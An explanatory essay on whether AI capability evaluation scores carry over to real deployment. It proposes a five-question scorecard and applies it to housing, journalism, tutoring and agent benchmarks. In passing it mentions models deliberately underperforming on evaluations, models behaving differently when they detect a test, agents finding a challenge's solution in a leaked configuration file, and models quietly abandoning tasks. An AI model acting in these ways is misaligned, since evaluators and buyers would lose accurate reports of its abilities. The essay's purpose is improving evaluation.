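# Judging the External Validity of AI Capability Evaluations: A Five-Question Scorecard

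## External validity and the five questions of the scorecard

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers run these tests on new models. Companies and public bodies consult the scores before they buy, and regulators use them to judge which models need safeguards. These readers mainly want to know how the system will perform in deployment, when people or organisations use it for real purposes. An evaluation has external validity to the extent that its result holds outside the evaluation setting.

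Here is an invented case in which a good test result doesn't carry over to real use. A city housing office wants software that reads incoming letters and flags the urgent ones, such as those about a threatened eviction or a broken boiler in January. A vendor reports that its language model correctly sorted 94% of 2,000 letters from the office's own archive. The count is accurate, and the model had never seen the letters before. The office buys the system, and within a month caseworkers are finding eviction notices at the bottom of the pile. Clerks had retyped every handwritten letter before filing it, so the archive was all clean text, while about a third of the daily post arrives as phone photographs of handwriting. The vendor had also let the model read each letter three times and take a majority vote, but the office's licence covers only one reading. Nobody had talked to a caseworker,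 who would have explained that a missed eviction does far more damage than a false alarm.

The office could have found all of this out beforehand by asking five questions:

1. Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation?
2. How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model?
3. Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set?
4. Did they evaluate a real application?
5. Did they identify and discuss the differences between test and deployment?

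A user is someone who works with the deployed system, or would if it were deployed. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field but may never use the system. The caseworkers are both users and domain experts. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's ability.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses "capability evaluation" more narrowly, leaving out impact evaluations. These measure the effects of a system after deployment, typically by treating its help as an intervention on human subjects. The scorecard also covers impact evaluations, because one may be the only direct check on whether a capability score holds outside the test, though excluding them is a sensible way to sort methods. It covers uplift studies too, which compare how well people do a task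 with and without AI help in an experiment.

### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true of the test setting itself and not an artefact of faulty method. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on testing general-purpose AI (GPAI) under European law, gives examples of how it fails. Rewording the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models) can change the result substantially. One set of graduate-level science questions gave noisy results across ten runs even when the wording stayed the same.

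The housing office's 94% had internal validity but lacked external validity. The reverse is harder to find. Suppose the vendor had run a pilot on the office's live post, and caseworkers had judged each letter with the model's flag already on their screens. People tend to go along with a flag they have just seen, so the agreement rate would be too high. The setting would be very realistic, but the rate would be inaccurate even for the pilot, leaving no sound result to apply elsewhere.

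Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. Suppose the vendor advertises the 94% as evidence that the model understands tenants' problems, but the model was detecting the red stamp that clerks had put on urgent letters. The claim about understanding is then false. If the clerks keep stamping letters after the purchase, though, the model may still achieve 94% in daily use, so a test can have external validity for a narrow purpose without construct validity. Conversely, a test on typed, unstamped letters could measure reading comprehension properly and still predict performance on photographed handwriting poorly.

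Authors disagree about where construct validity belongs. Paskov and colleagues place it inside external validity. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, treats the two as related concepts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) keeps all three kinds of validity apart and ties internal validity to whether access to AI caused the observed difference. Keeping them apart seems better for a scorecard, since the stamp example shows that one can hold without the other. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) also distinguishes claims about a criterion, such as the share of urgent letters that the system catches, from claims about a construct, such as comprehension. This distinction helps in deciding which kind of validity is at stake, since a buyer who only needs the criterion can often ignore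 the construct.

External validity also depends on the target. The trial guidelines list other populations, tasks, organisations and versions of the AI system as separate targets to which a finding may or may not extend, and they warn against extending it to future models. The letter-sorting test, for example, might be an excellent guide for a neighbouring office that receives only typed post.

### Where the questions come from

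Much of the scorecard comes from *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh et al., 2022), a survey of 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language processing and half on computer vision. Five contained no evaluation of a model. Of the other 195, 175 reported results on IID test data, meaning data drawn independently from the same distribution as the development data. Only 53 used non-IID data, deliberately drawn from a different distribution (some papers used both). Error bars of any kind appeared in 26 papers, and tests of statistical significance in 31.

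Those 175 papers are not necessarily flawed. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which compares learning algorithms, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses how a model will behave among the people and machinery of a particular use. They point out that whether a glass is good depends on whether it is for a toddler or for serving wine to your boss. IID data suit a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm generalises. The problem arises when someone uses the researcher's score to judge a model for a particular application.

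Judging an application by that number requires accepting six assumptions, which Hutchinson and colleagues write as a chain of approximations. X is the inputs (here, letters), Y is the correct labels, and Ŷ is the model's labels. Lowercase symbols are single cases, E is an average, P is a probability, and a prime marks the test sample.

Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E[Utility(ŷ, y)] ≈ P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

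Each ≈ is an assumption, and each throws something away:

- Consequentialism: only the direct results of using the model matter. How the developers obtained the letters, and whether tenants accept having a machine read them, drops out.
- Abstractability from context: inputs, correct labels and predictions can stand in for the whole office. Lost here is what caseworkers do with a flag, including whether they stop reading the unflagged letters.
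- Input myopia: once the model has made its prediction, the evaluation can forget the input. Nobody then checks whether errors cluster in handwritten letters.
- Quantifiability: a number can express the effect on each tenant, and an average can express the effect on all of them.
- Equivalent failures: a missed eviction counts the same as a false alarm about a dripping tap.
- Test data validity: accuracy on the sample is close to accuracy on the real post.

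It matters to consider all six assumptions together because most improvements to testing address only one. Hutchinson and colleagues note that some robustness tests deal with shifts in the data but keep the other five assumptions, and some fairness tests break results down by group but keep most of the others. A scorecard whose only question was about unusual data would have the same weakness. They recommend a wider range of changes: evaluations built around the application, participatory methods for choosing tests, special attention to rare inputs, and testing modelled on software engineering, with non-IID data, varied stress conditions and failures of differing severity.

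The survey is dated in one respect. It covers papers from a period when researchers usually trained a model for one task on one dataset, so "the same distribution" had a clear meaning. Present-day language models have no such clearly defined training set. The closest equivalent is a held-out part of the same benchmark on which the evaluators tuned their prompts. The argument about the six assumptions still holds because it doesn't depend on the survey's counts.

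An earlier review by Liao and colleagues (2021) of 107 papers from several branches of machine learning divided evaluation failures into internal and external ones. Hutchinson and colleagues draw on it to raise a concern that falls between the two. When a research community reuses a test set for years, its models may come to fit that test set better than the task it is meant to represent.

In a list of practices meant for regulators, Paskov and colleagues ask evaluators to promote external validity by defining the risk they are measuring, involving domain experts in the design, eliciting the model strongly, and documenting how the test environment resembles and differs from the real one. As a cautionary case, they cite Meta's test of how readily Llama 3 complied with harmful requests. Meta ran the test with the model's safeguards in place, although anyone could cheaply remove them by fine-tuning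 (further training on a small set of examples). The result might have been correct for the model as released, but it was a poor proxy for the risk. The test measured what the model tends to do more than what it can do, but capability evaluations face the same kind of gap between test and deployment.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) extends that approach by compiling practices for benchmarks and uplift studies, arranged by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation. It covers internal validity and reproducibility as well as external validity, so it is much broader than the five questions.

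No published scorecard appears to have exactly these five items. The questions about elicitation and the record of differences come from Paskov and colleagues, and those about stress tests and real applications come from Hutchinson and colleagues. The question about users and experts combines Hutchinson and colleagues' participatory methods with the expert input that Paskov and colleagues call for. The four-mark scale below comes from neither source. It may be most similar to Evaluation Cards, a structured public collection of information about how AI models have been tested. The makers' paper, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, treats each published evaluation as a claim and each absent field as a claim not made.

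### What official guidance requires

External validity has also entered regulation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

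Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines an evaluation as externally valid when its results are calibrated well enough to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Signatories can demonstrate this by, for example, documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real-world context, but the code largely lets them decide how to prove external validity.

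It is far more specific about elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model, including when the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. They must also match its expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools and an equivalent scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act). Evaluation teams need relevant domain knowledge, which a PhD or three years' work in the field can demonstrate. The appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

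Judged by the five questions, the appendix covers elicitation and experts well, but it gives ordinary users no part in the design. The glossary also lists rerunning a test under different conditions and in different environments as possible evidence of internal validity. So a company could satisfy the code's wording on external validity by carefully describing its test environment, without stress-testing the model's capabilities.

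The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 guidance defines external validity as whether results under test conditions "generalise to real-world conditions". External validity is one of the guidance's three principles for designing a test procedure, along with comparability and cost control. The procedure should reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical. For a customer-facing application, that means using prompts, an interaction style and a difficulty level close to those in actual customer use.

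The principles conflict with each other. Identical prompts make two models easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model can do, and realistic tests cost more. Under NAAIMES, the right balance depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Its guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly existing ones. It excludes uplift studies, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, which raise many of the hardest questions about external validity. It does cover one problem that the housing office never had to consider, which is that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test. The model may have identified the input as a likely test even if it never says so.

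### Rating an evaluation

A rating only makes sense once the rater has written down the claim that the evaluation is supposed to support. OpenAI advises evaluators to state this claim in their reports, and distinguishes between claims about whether a model can plausibly produce a capability, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare. The same experiment may get different ratings for the claim "the model can sort letters" and the claim "the model will sort this office's letters."

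The four possible marks are "met", "partly met", "not met" and "not reported". The last two are easy to confuse. "Not met" requires evidence that the evaluators left something out or did it in a way that doesn't support the claim. "Not reported" means that the available record is not enough to decide. If the vendor's brochure omits who designed the letter test, the office should put "not reported" for the first question. If it then calls the vendor and learns that no caseworker took part, the mark becomes "not met". A "not reported" mark is a reason to ask the vendor for the missing information, while a "not met" mark is a reason to run another test or trust the score less.

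| Question | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Both groups helped decide what to test and what counts as success | One group did, or people only reviewed or labelled finished items | The record shows that developers or researchers designed it alone | The report gives no account of who designed it, or mentions "experts" without their role |
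| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Prompts, tools, attempts and budget are public and fit the claim | The main settings are public, but one that matters is missing or fits only part of the claim | The known settings clearly don't fit the claim | A score appears without the settings behind it |
| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | They chose hard, rare or altered conditions relevant to the use and give those results separately | They tried one narrow change, or folded the results into an average | They used only IID data | The report leaves the origin of the test data unclear |
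| Did they evaluate a real application? | They tested the system in its actual use, with its users, and measured consequences | They simulated the use, or tested the real system without users or consequences | They tested a model on isolated tasks | The record leaves it unclear what system they tested, or in what setting |
| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | They name the important differences and argue how each would change the result | They give a list without effects, or a general caveat | The full report has no such discussion | Only a summary is public, and the full report may contain the discussion |

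A mark of "met" on the first question requires both experts and users because they notice different things. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models propose for judging a model's answers. Experts contributed criteria based on knowledge of the field, lay users raised more immediate concerns, and the language models' suggestions were often generic. In some evaluations, the users can't be invited, such as when the claim concerns what a criminal could do with a model. Experts on such criminals then have to stand in for them, and the rater should record the substitution beside the mark.

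Stronger elicitation isn't always better. Paskov and colleagues recommend it with regulators in mind, because regulators worry about the most that a skilled and determined person could get out of a model. The same advice would do harm in the housing office's case, where strong elicitation, in the form of three readings and a majority vote, inflated the score relative to what the office had paid for. The European code covers both situations by requiring elicitation to match both potential misusers and expected use. A rater should therefore ask whose elicitation the claim is about before asking whether the settings fit.

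A stress test uses deliberately hard, rare or altered conditions to find where performance breaks down. NAAIMES advises evaluators to split a benchmark into a handful of items for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that they leave untouched until the final run. This protects against overfitting, in which settings work well only on the items used for tuning. But a random split leaves the final items resembling the tuning items, so it doesn't amount to a stress test. Even if the vendor had followed this advice, all of its reserved letters would have been typed. Evaluators can also use stress test results to make a rough forecast for a new setting, if they reweight the results by how often each condition occurs there.

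The rating on the applications question depends on what was tested. NAAIMES's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) stresses that users meet a model inside a larger product with document search, filters and tools. A score for the model alone may be too high or too low for the product. An evaluation that tests the whole product in a laboratory is rated "partly met". The full mark requires real users and some measure of what happened to them or their work. In the housing office, that would mean counting the tenants who got help in time.

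Unlike the others, the last question concerns the discussion itself, so a complete report that omits it scores "not met". "Not reported" applies only when the complete report isn't public. This question is also the easiest to satisfy. The vendor could have written one honest paragraph about typed letters, triple readings and the consequences of a missed eviction without running any new tests. The office would then have known to try the model on a week's photographs before signing.

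The scorecard gives no total because adding the marks would assume that a good answer to one question makes up for a bad answer to another. Hutchinson and colleagues warn against reducing a model's usefulness to one number and suggest that careful comparison may yield only a partial ordering, in which some models cannot be ranked against each other. The same applies to evaluations. A vendor with caseworkers on the design team, published prompts, a live pilot and a frank list of limitations would have four good marks out of five. But if the office accepted only typed forms during the two-week pilot, those marks would not make up for the missing stress test, because nothing would have tested how the system handles other forms.

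## Designing evaluations with journalists and teachers

In 2025, 23 people who work in or around American journalism spent a day discussing how to test AI models for newsroom use. AI companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, but an editor can learn little from them about which model to use for which job. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI promoted as better at visual reasoning. In the writers' own tests, the model was slightly better at tracing where photographs came from. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it clearly worse than an older OpenAI model at geolocation (working out where an image was taken).

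Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) helped to run the workshop and report on it in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*. Ten participants came from long-established news organisations, five from universities, three from non-profit or public media, and one each from a digital outlet, a news agency, a local outlet, a start-up and a software company. Only three had "reporter" in their job title, and many of the others were engineers, strategists or directors. The organisers invited people who had already used or built generative AI for news, so journalists who avoid it were not included.

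Beforehand, participants rated newsroom tasks and journalistic values from 1 to 7 by how important it was to benchmark them. The organisers used these ratings and earlier research to choose six uses of AI: extracting information from documents, searching by meaning, summarising, turning a story into another format, background research, and fact-checking. They also chose six values, including accuracy, transparency and timeliness. Each participant spent 90 minutes in a small group on one use and another 90 on one value. The groups on uses discussed which tasks mattered most, what counts as a high-quality result and who decides, how to set up a test case, and where the data might come from.

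Many participants doubted that one dataset could represent all of journalism and preferred a "cookbook" that newsrooms could adapt. Li and colleagues built a prototype cookbook of three computational notebooks (documents that mix explanation with runnable code), each of which repeats a step from a published investigation. One notebook uses reports by the freedom-of-information officers of US federal agencies. From each report, models extract the year, the agency, whether the agency uses AI to process records, and the passage that mentions this. The correct answers come from annotations that volunteers for the news site MuckRock had already made on the same reports.

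### How the journalists' concerns changed the benchmark

Participants found accuracy hard to define apart from a task. A reporter looking for one particular document and a reporter searching an archive for everything relevant need different things from a search tool. The prototype therefore ties its metrics to the task, and the freedom-of-information notebook scores accuracy separately for the year, the agency and the use of AI. Averaging these scores would put all five tested models between 0.74 and 0.76. But on whether agencies use AI, the question the story was about, Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, scored 0.73 and GPT-5 scored 0.67. The gaps are small and come without error bars, but an editor choosing a model for this story could at least compare scores on the relevant question.

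Participants also warned that a small change in context could make a test useless to them. For example, a summary for a reporter's background reading needs different qualities from one that readers will see. Li and colleagues responded by choosing three investigations whose source material differed in file format, structure and the mix of text and images. Each notebook has a table of these features, so a newsroom can check how closely its own task matches the tested one.

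The data caused more disagreement. Deciding which answers are right takes professional judgement, and newsrooms have little time for it. Some participants wanted private test data, which models couldn't have seen in training, while others thought this would make the results less transparent. The prototype uses annotations that data journalists had already published, and a newsroom can substitute its own documents without sharing them. People also differ in how they write prompts, and one group wanted separate tests for novices and experts. The notebooks keep the prompt and the list of models in separate blocks of code that are easy to edit.

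Li and colleagues, rather than the journalists, chose which of the six uses to build the prototype around, and they picked information extraction largely because open data existed for it. The survey also didn't fully capture what participants cared about. They had rated efficiency low, so the organisers gave it no group of its own, but it came up in two of the groups once people began describing actual jobs.

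Still, the workshop's list of tasks looks quite different from one based on the available data. *Reading the News* (2026) introduces BonEval, a Swedish journalism benchmark built mainly by turning published articles into tests. In five of its tasks, models write an article's headline, opening paragraph or summary, classify its topic, or pick out its main named entities. The sixth uses general-knowledge quizzes. A published article supplies material for checking most of these answers, but it usually has no full record of the searching, background research and fact-checking behind it, which make up half of the workshop's list.

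### Judging the chatbot and judging the criteria

Participation can also go less smoothly. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe 12 weeks that one of them spent inside a team at a private US university. The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises university instructors on their teaching. Its domain experts were mostly consultants from the university's teaching centre, whose job is to give such advice.

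The team couldn't afford to have experts rate every answer, so it used a second language model to score the chatbot's answers against written criteria. The developers first drafted the criteria from online guides to good practice. They found the drafts generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve them.

The experts kept judging the chatbot instead of the scoring criteria. The confusion is understandable, since the chatbot advised an instructor, the judge model scored the advice, and the experts were supposed to assess the criteria behind the score. When an expert disliked an answer that had scored well, the fault might lie in the criterion's wording or in how the judge model applied it. Consultants assess teaching advice every day, but they had never assessed instructions for a machine that does the same. One said it took a minute to work out "what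 we were actually evaluating". Others wanted to see the criteria in advance so they could connect them to their own work.

The format made this worse because experts could reword a criterion but couldn't rerun the judge model to see whether the score changed. One expert suggested letting them do so. Without that option, they made small edits to wording, scales and context and left the structure alone. A complaint about one answer may help to fix that answer, but if the criterion stays the same, the judge model will probably approve similar answers later.

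The team gave up some of the experts' influence at almost every stage. It had wanted to record real consultations, but recording might have put instructors off and damaged the trust that consultations depend on. Staged conversations with four volunteers produced too little data. Eighteen experts then typed advice to a simulated instructor, producing over 130 dialogues. These were still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modeled on them and, short of time, never evaluated the synthetic ones directly. Experts also began scoring the chatbot's answers, but the work was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how experts think.

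The most worrying trade-off concerned the criteria. The technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it might not be important, and the team would try another. That makes sense for comparing two models, because a criterion that both always pass can't separate them, but it makes less sense for predicting use. If both models always handled an instructor's confidential problem discreetly, the team would replace that criterion. Instructors would still depend on that discretion, and a later version might fail at it without the evaluation detecting the failure.

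### Four levels of involvement

"We involved experts" can therefore mean very different things. There are roughly four levels, and each leaves fewer decisions to the developers than the one before:

- Labelling answers. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* compares models' output with 646 annotations across 43 news articles. People who only label decide what the right answers are, after someone else has chosen the articles and the question.
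- Writing tasks. Linguists and literary scholars wrote the 236 questions in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models analyse language. Specialists know which questions are revealing, though users may never ask anything like them.
- Setting the criteria of success, as the teaching consultants tried to do.
- Deciding what should be tested at all. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose doing this before choosing any metric. In their example, a rail operator is considering software that ranks job applicants, and one of the questions is whether it saves staff time or creates rework.

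The later levels matter more for external validity because good labels can't fix a badly chosen target. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a definition in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. They held six workshops, also with 23 participants in total, on "erasure" (roughly, speech that disempowers social groups by denying or flattening their differences). Erasure is a tendency of models, not a capability, but capability tests need definitions too. Participants worked from their own examples before seeing the researchers' definition, and they largely agreed with it.

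They also found gaps in the definition, which covered only single statements. One participant argued that it becomes erasure if a model asked for love stories is still writing about heterosexual couples after 100 requests. A test based on that view would have to score patterns across many outputs, a need that might not emerge from having experts label single outputs.

### Why experts and users disagree

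Journalists testing newsroom tools are both domain experts and users. In tutoring, the experts are usually teachers and the users are students. In *SPHERE*, a template for documenting evaluations of interactive AI systems, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish an evaluator's expertise from whether they are an intended user. They cite teachers' evaluation of a tutoring system meant for students, and warn that experts' perceptions may not match those of users.

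Students can value things that a teacher reading transcripts would never notice. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) asked cybersecurity students to compare an AI tutor with human teaching assistants. Of those who made the comparison, 61% rated the AI worse at clearing up confusion and 58% rated it worse for understanding concepts. When students described its advantages in their own words, they most often mentioned its constant availability, and some mentioned lower social barriers, such as not feeling judged. Teachers could reasonably conclude that the AI tutor is inferior, but students might still have good reasons to use it regularly.

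Neither group's opinion settles whether students learn. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring, cites a 0.725 correlation between its automatic scores and experts' scores as confirmation of validity. This is decent evidence that the scores reflect expert opinion, but experts could be wrong about what helps. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) found that optimising a model for a teaching metric made its tutoring worse. The most heavily penalised fault was monotony, which a rubric can't detect if it scores each of the tutor's moves separately.

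Some evaluations look at students' behaviour instead. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) measures whether programming students act on a tutor's feedback and whether they apply it correctly. *StudentBench* (2026) tests what students can do without help after tutoring, and on that test AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Users and experts can still help decide which skills the final test should cover.

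### Does participation make scores better predictors?

Involving users and experts in designing a test plausibly makes its scores better predictors of performance in deployment. They know which inputs occur in practice, which errors are serious and what people do with the outputs, so a test that reflects their knowledge should resemble deployment more closely.

The first half of this claim has some support. The journalists changed the format of their benchmark, and the erasure workshops exposed gaps in a definition that researchers had worked out carefully. The second half is almost untested. A proper test would run the same models on two benchmarks for the same job, one designed with users and experts and one without, and see which ranking better matched results in deployment. No published study appears to have done this. Nguyen and colleagues stopped before building a measuring instrument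 and leave open whether such input would make one more valid. Holmes and colleagues observe that researchers often fail to check whether even carefully defined targets track what happens in deployment. Their own rail example is only an illustration and has no results.

Involving practitioners in the design of an evaluation may not make its scores predict real use. Doctors wrote the scenarios for a trial of medical advice to the public, but the models' scores when tested alone were a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help. For now, participation is best seen as a way to find what an evaluation leaves out. It gives a buyer reason to expect fewer surprises, but it can't replace a check against real use.

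The most obvious objection to involving experts is the time it takes. One teaching expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting before the problems began to repeat. The same expert was uneasy about handing over "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the work, so experts may lose more than time by taking part. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the definition and then let an automated instrument apply it at scale. That is sensible, but Szymanski and colleagues show that much of the experts' influence can be lost in the automation. Bringing experts back briefly to check a sample of the automated scores would take far less of their time than having them score everything.

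Panels are also small and unrepresentative. The journalism workshop had one person from local media, and the erasure participants were mostly aged 25 to 34, lived within reach of New York City and leaned liberal. Some panels use stand-ins for the intended users. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), university students played the learners for a tutor meant for grades 7 to 10. How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. One caseworker could have told the housing office that tenants send photographs of handwriting. But the office would need records or a representative sample to learn what share of letters arrive that way, or how most tenants would weigh a delay against an error.

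A harder problem is token consultation, in which developers ask for opinions and then do what they had planned. Participants may make this easy. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown a finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable, and therefore advise facilitators to ask explicitly what is missing. An outsider can check for tokenism by asking the evaluators what changed as a result of the consultation. Li and colleagues can cite a different kind of benchmark, and the InstructAI team some rewording.

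Finally, participation can make scores harder to compare. If every newsroom edits the cookbook, a 0.9 at one and a 0.8 at another may not show which has the better model. Participants were divided, and some wanted an industry standard for deciding whether to adopt a new model. A newsroom can run the published notebook unchanged to compare its scores with others', and run its own version to decide whether to adopt a model. This takes more work, and a small newsroom that can run only one should probably run its own.

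### Rating the journalism benchmark

The ratings below apply to the claim that a model's scores in the prototype notebooks show how well it would extract information for a newsroom's own stories. Li and colleagues claim less and offer the notebooks as templates, but a busy editor could easily read the scores this way.

| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Met | Journalism professionals, who are both, helped to choose the uses and values and discussed what counts as success. The researchers made the final choice of task. |
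| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met | The notebooks include the prompts and the code that runs them. But the scores come from preset prompts, while journalists at the workshop described revising theirs until the output was good enough. |
| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Partly met | The three notebooks cover different formats and kinds of material. None deliberately looks for the breaking point, for example with the poor scans that journalists raised when they saw the prototype at a webinar. |
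| Did they evaluate a real application? | Not met | The documents come from real investigations, but the models perform one isolated step after the story is finished. No reporter uses the output, and nobody measures the effect on a story. |
| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Partly met | The notebooks list features of the context and limitations of the data, and the paper discusses how newsrooms vary. Neither estimates how much a given difference would change a score. |

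## How prompts, tools and budgets change agent benchmark scores

The journalism notebooks give a model a prompt and collect its answer. An AI agent is a model inside a scaffold that lets it search the web, run code or query a database, look at the result and decide what to do next, sometimes over thousands of steps. Someone must choose its tools, instructions and stopping point, and each choice can change the score even when the model stays the same.

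Most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also read the logs, which record what the agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader judged the outcome. They read hundreds of public logs from agent benchmarks and leaderboards, including SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, and checked their findings against reports from testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They also did a detailed case study of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark made by the company Sierra. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent serves a customer, played by another model, while following the airline's written policy. The runs covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

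Kirgis and colleagues draw four threats to external validity from the logs. Results are brittle, because a small change to the prompt, scaffold or budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) can reverse them. Bottlenecks such as pop-ups and CAPTCHAs can keep a web agent from being useful even as its scores rise. Progress can also stay hidden when agents don't finish tasks. On a scientific coding benchmark, some agents wrote tests for their own code and got better intermediate results, but hardly any finished a task. Finally, a pass mark doesn't measure qualities such as whether other people can read the code. Better elicitation mainly helps with brittleness, since an agent with perfect prompts and an unlimited budget could still write unreadable code.

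### The settings behind a score

A reader needs to know at least eight settings to interpret an agent's score, and published papers often omit some of them. Most of the figures Kirgis and colleagues give for these settings' effects come from other groups' experiments.

- Prompt. Clear instructions raise a score, and conflicting ones lower it. In one evaluation, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible. Wording matters too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often cope with a server failure but go wrong when the same request arrives in different words.
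- Examples. Worked examples in the prompt can raise a score by showing the format that the grader expects. They can lower it if the agent copies their irrelevant features, and they take up space that a long task may need.
- Reasoning effort. This is how much a model writes to itself before it acts or answers. More usually helps, up to a point. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because accuracy on one hard exam reportedly peaks there.
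- Tools. The research group Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Tools can also inflate a score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the solution to one hacking challenge in a configuration file left within their reach.
- Scaffold. Epoch AI, another research group, found that a better scaffold raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. Developers increasingly tune their models to their own scaffolds, so a test with a public one may understate what customers get.
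- Attempts. Extra chances raise the score if one success is enough and lower it if every attempt must succeed.
- Token and time limits. A tight limit turns unfinished work into failure. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), about two thirds of attempts at tasks in code repositories hit a limit when the agent had 24 turns and about 16,000 tokens of context. On the other kinds of task, 389 of 399 attempts ended with a submitted answer under the same limits.
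- Refusals. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models refusing hacking tasks outright or quietly giving up on them. Counting these as failures makes the model look less able than it is. Leaving them out raises the score, which would mislead a buyer whose staff will meet the same refusals.

Whether a setting is wrong depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit that stops an agent midway through a cyberattack. If the benchmark is supposed to measure general hacking ability, the score is an underestimate. If it is supposed to measure this model with this scaffold and budget, the score is accurate but may not apply to anyone with a different budget.

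### Ten attempts at one task

Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of single attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Evaluators call this measure pass@10. A stricter measure, pass^10, is the chance that all ten succeed, which here is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. τ-Bench results usually use the stricter type of measure.

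The three figures describe the same agent but suit different claims. The 97% suits a claim about a criminal who can try ten times to break into a server and will know at once if an attempt works. The 30% suits a claim about a customer who takes the first answer, and the 0.24% suits one about an airline that wants five customers with the same request to all get the right result.

The 97% also depends on a checker that always recognises a successful attempt. If the checker accepts every successful attempt but also one failed attempt in five, and the user takes the first attempt it accepts, the success rate falls to about 68%. A majority vote may be worse than no checking. If the failed attempts all give the same wrong answer, at least six of the ten attempts must be right to outvote it, which happens only about 5% of the time.

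Real attempts aren't independent in the way the formula requires. The 30% is often an average over a whole benchmark. An agent that always solves 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70 scores 30% whether it gets one attempt or ten. Attempts at a single task can also fail for the same reason. In τ-Bench Airline, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changes only the price, so an agent that does everything right may fail every time.

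Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, offer a way to write this down:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score on question i and θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on it. The next terms are shifts caused by the wording of the question (x), by settings such as how much randomness the model uses (h), and by context such as the system prompt (c). Only the last term, ε, is random error. Repeating a test averages out ε but not the shifts. If the model misreads the prompt, ten attempts with that prompt will mostly repeat the misreading, and the evaluator would learn more from ten different wordings.

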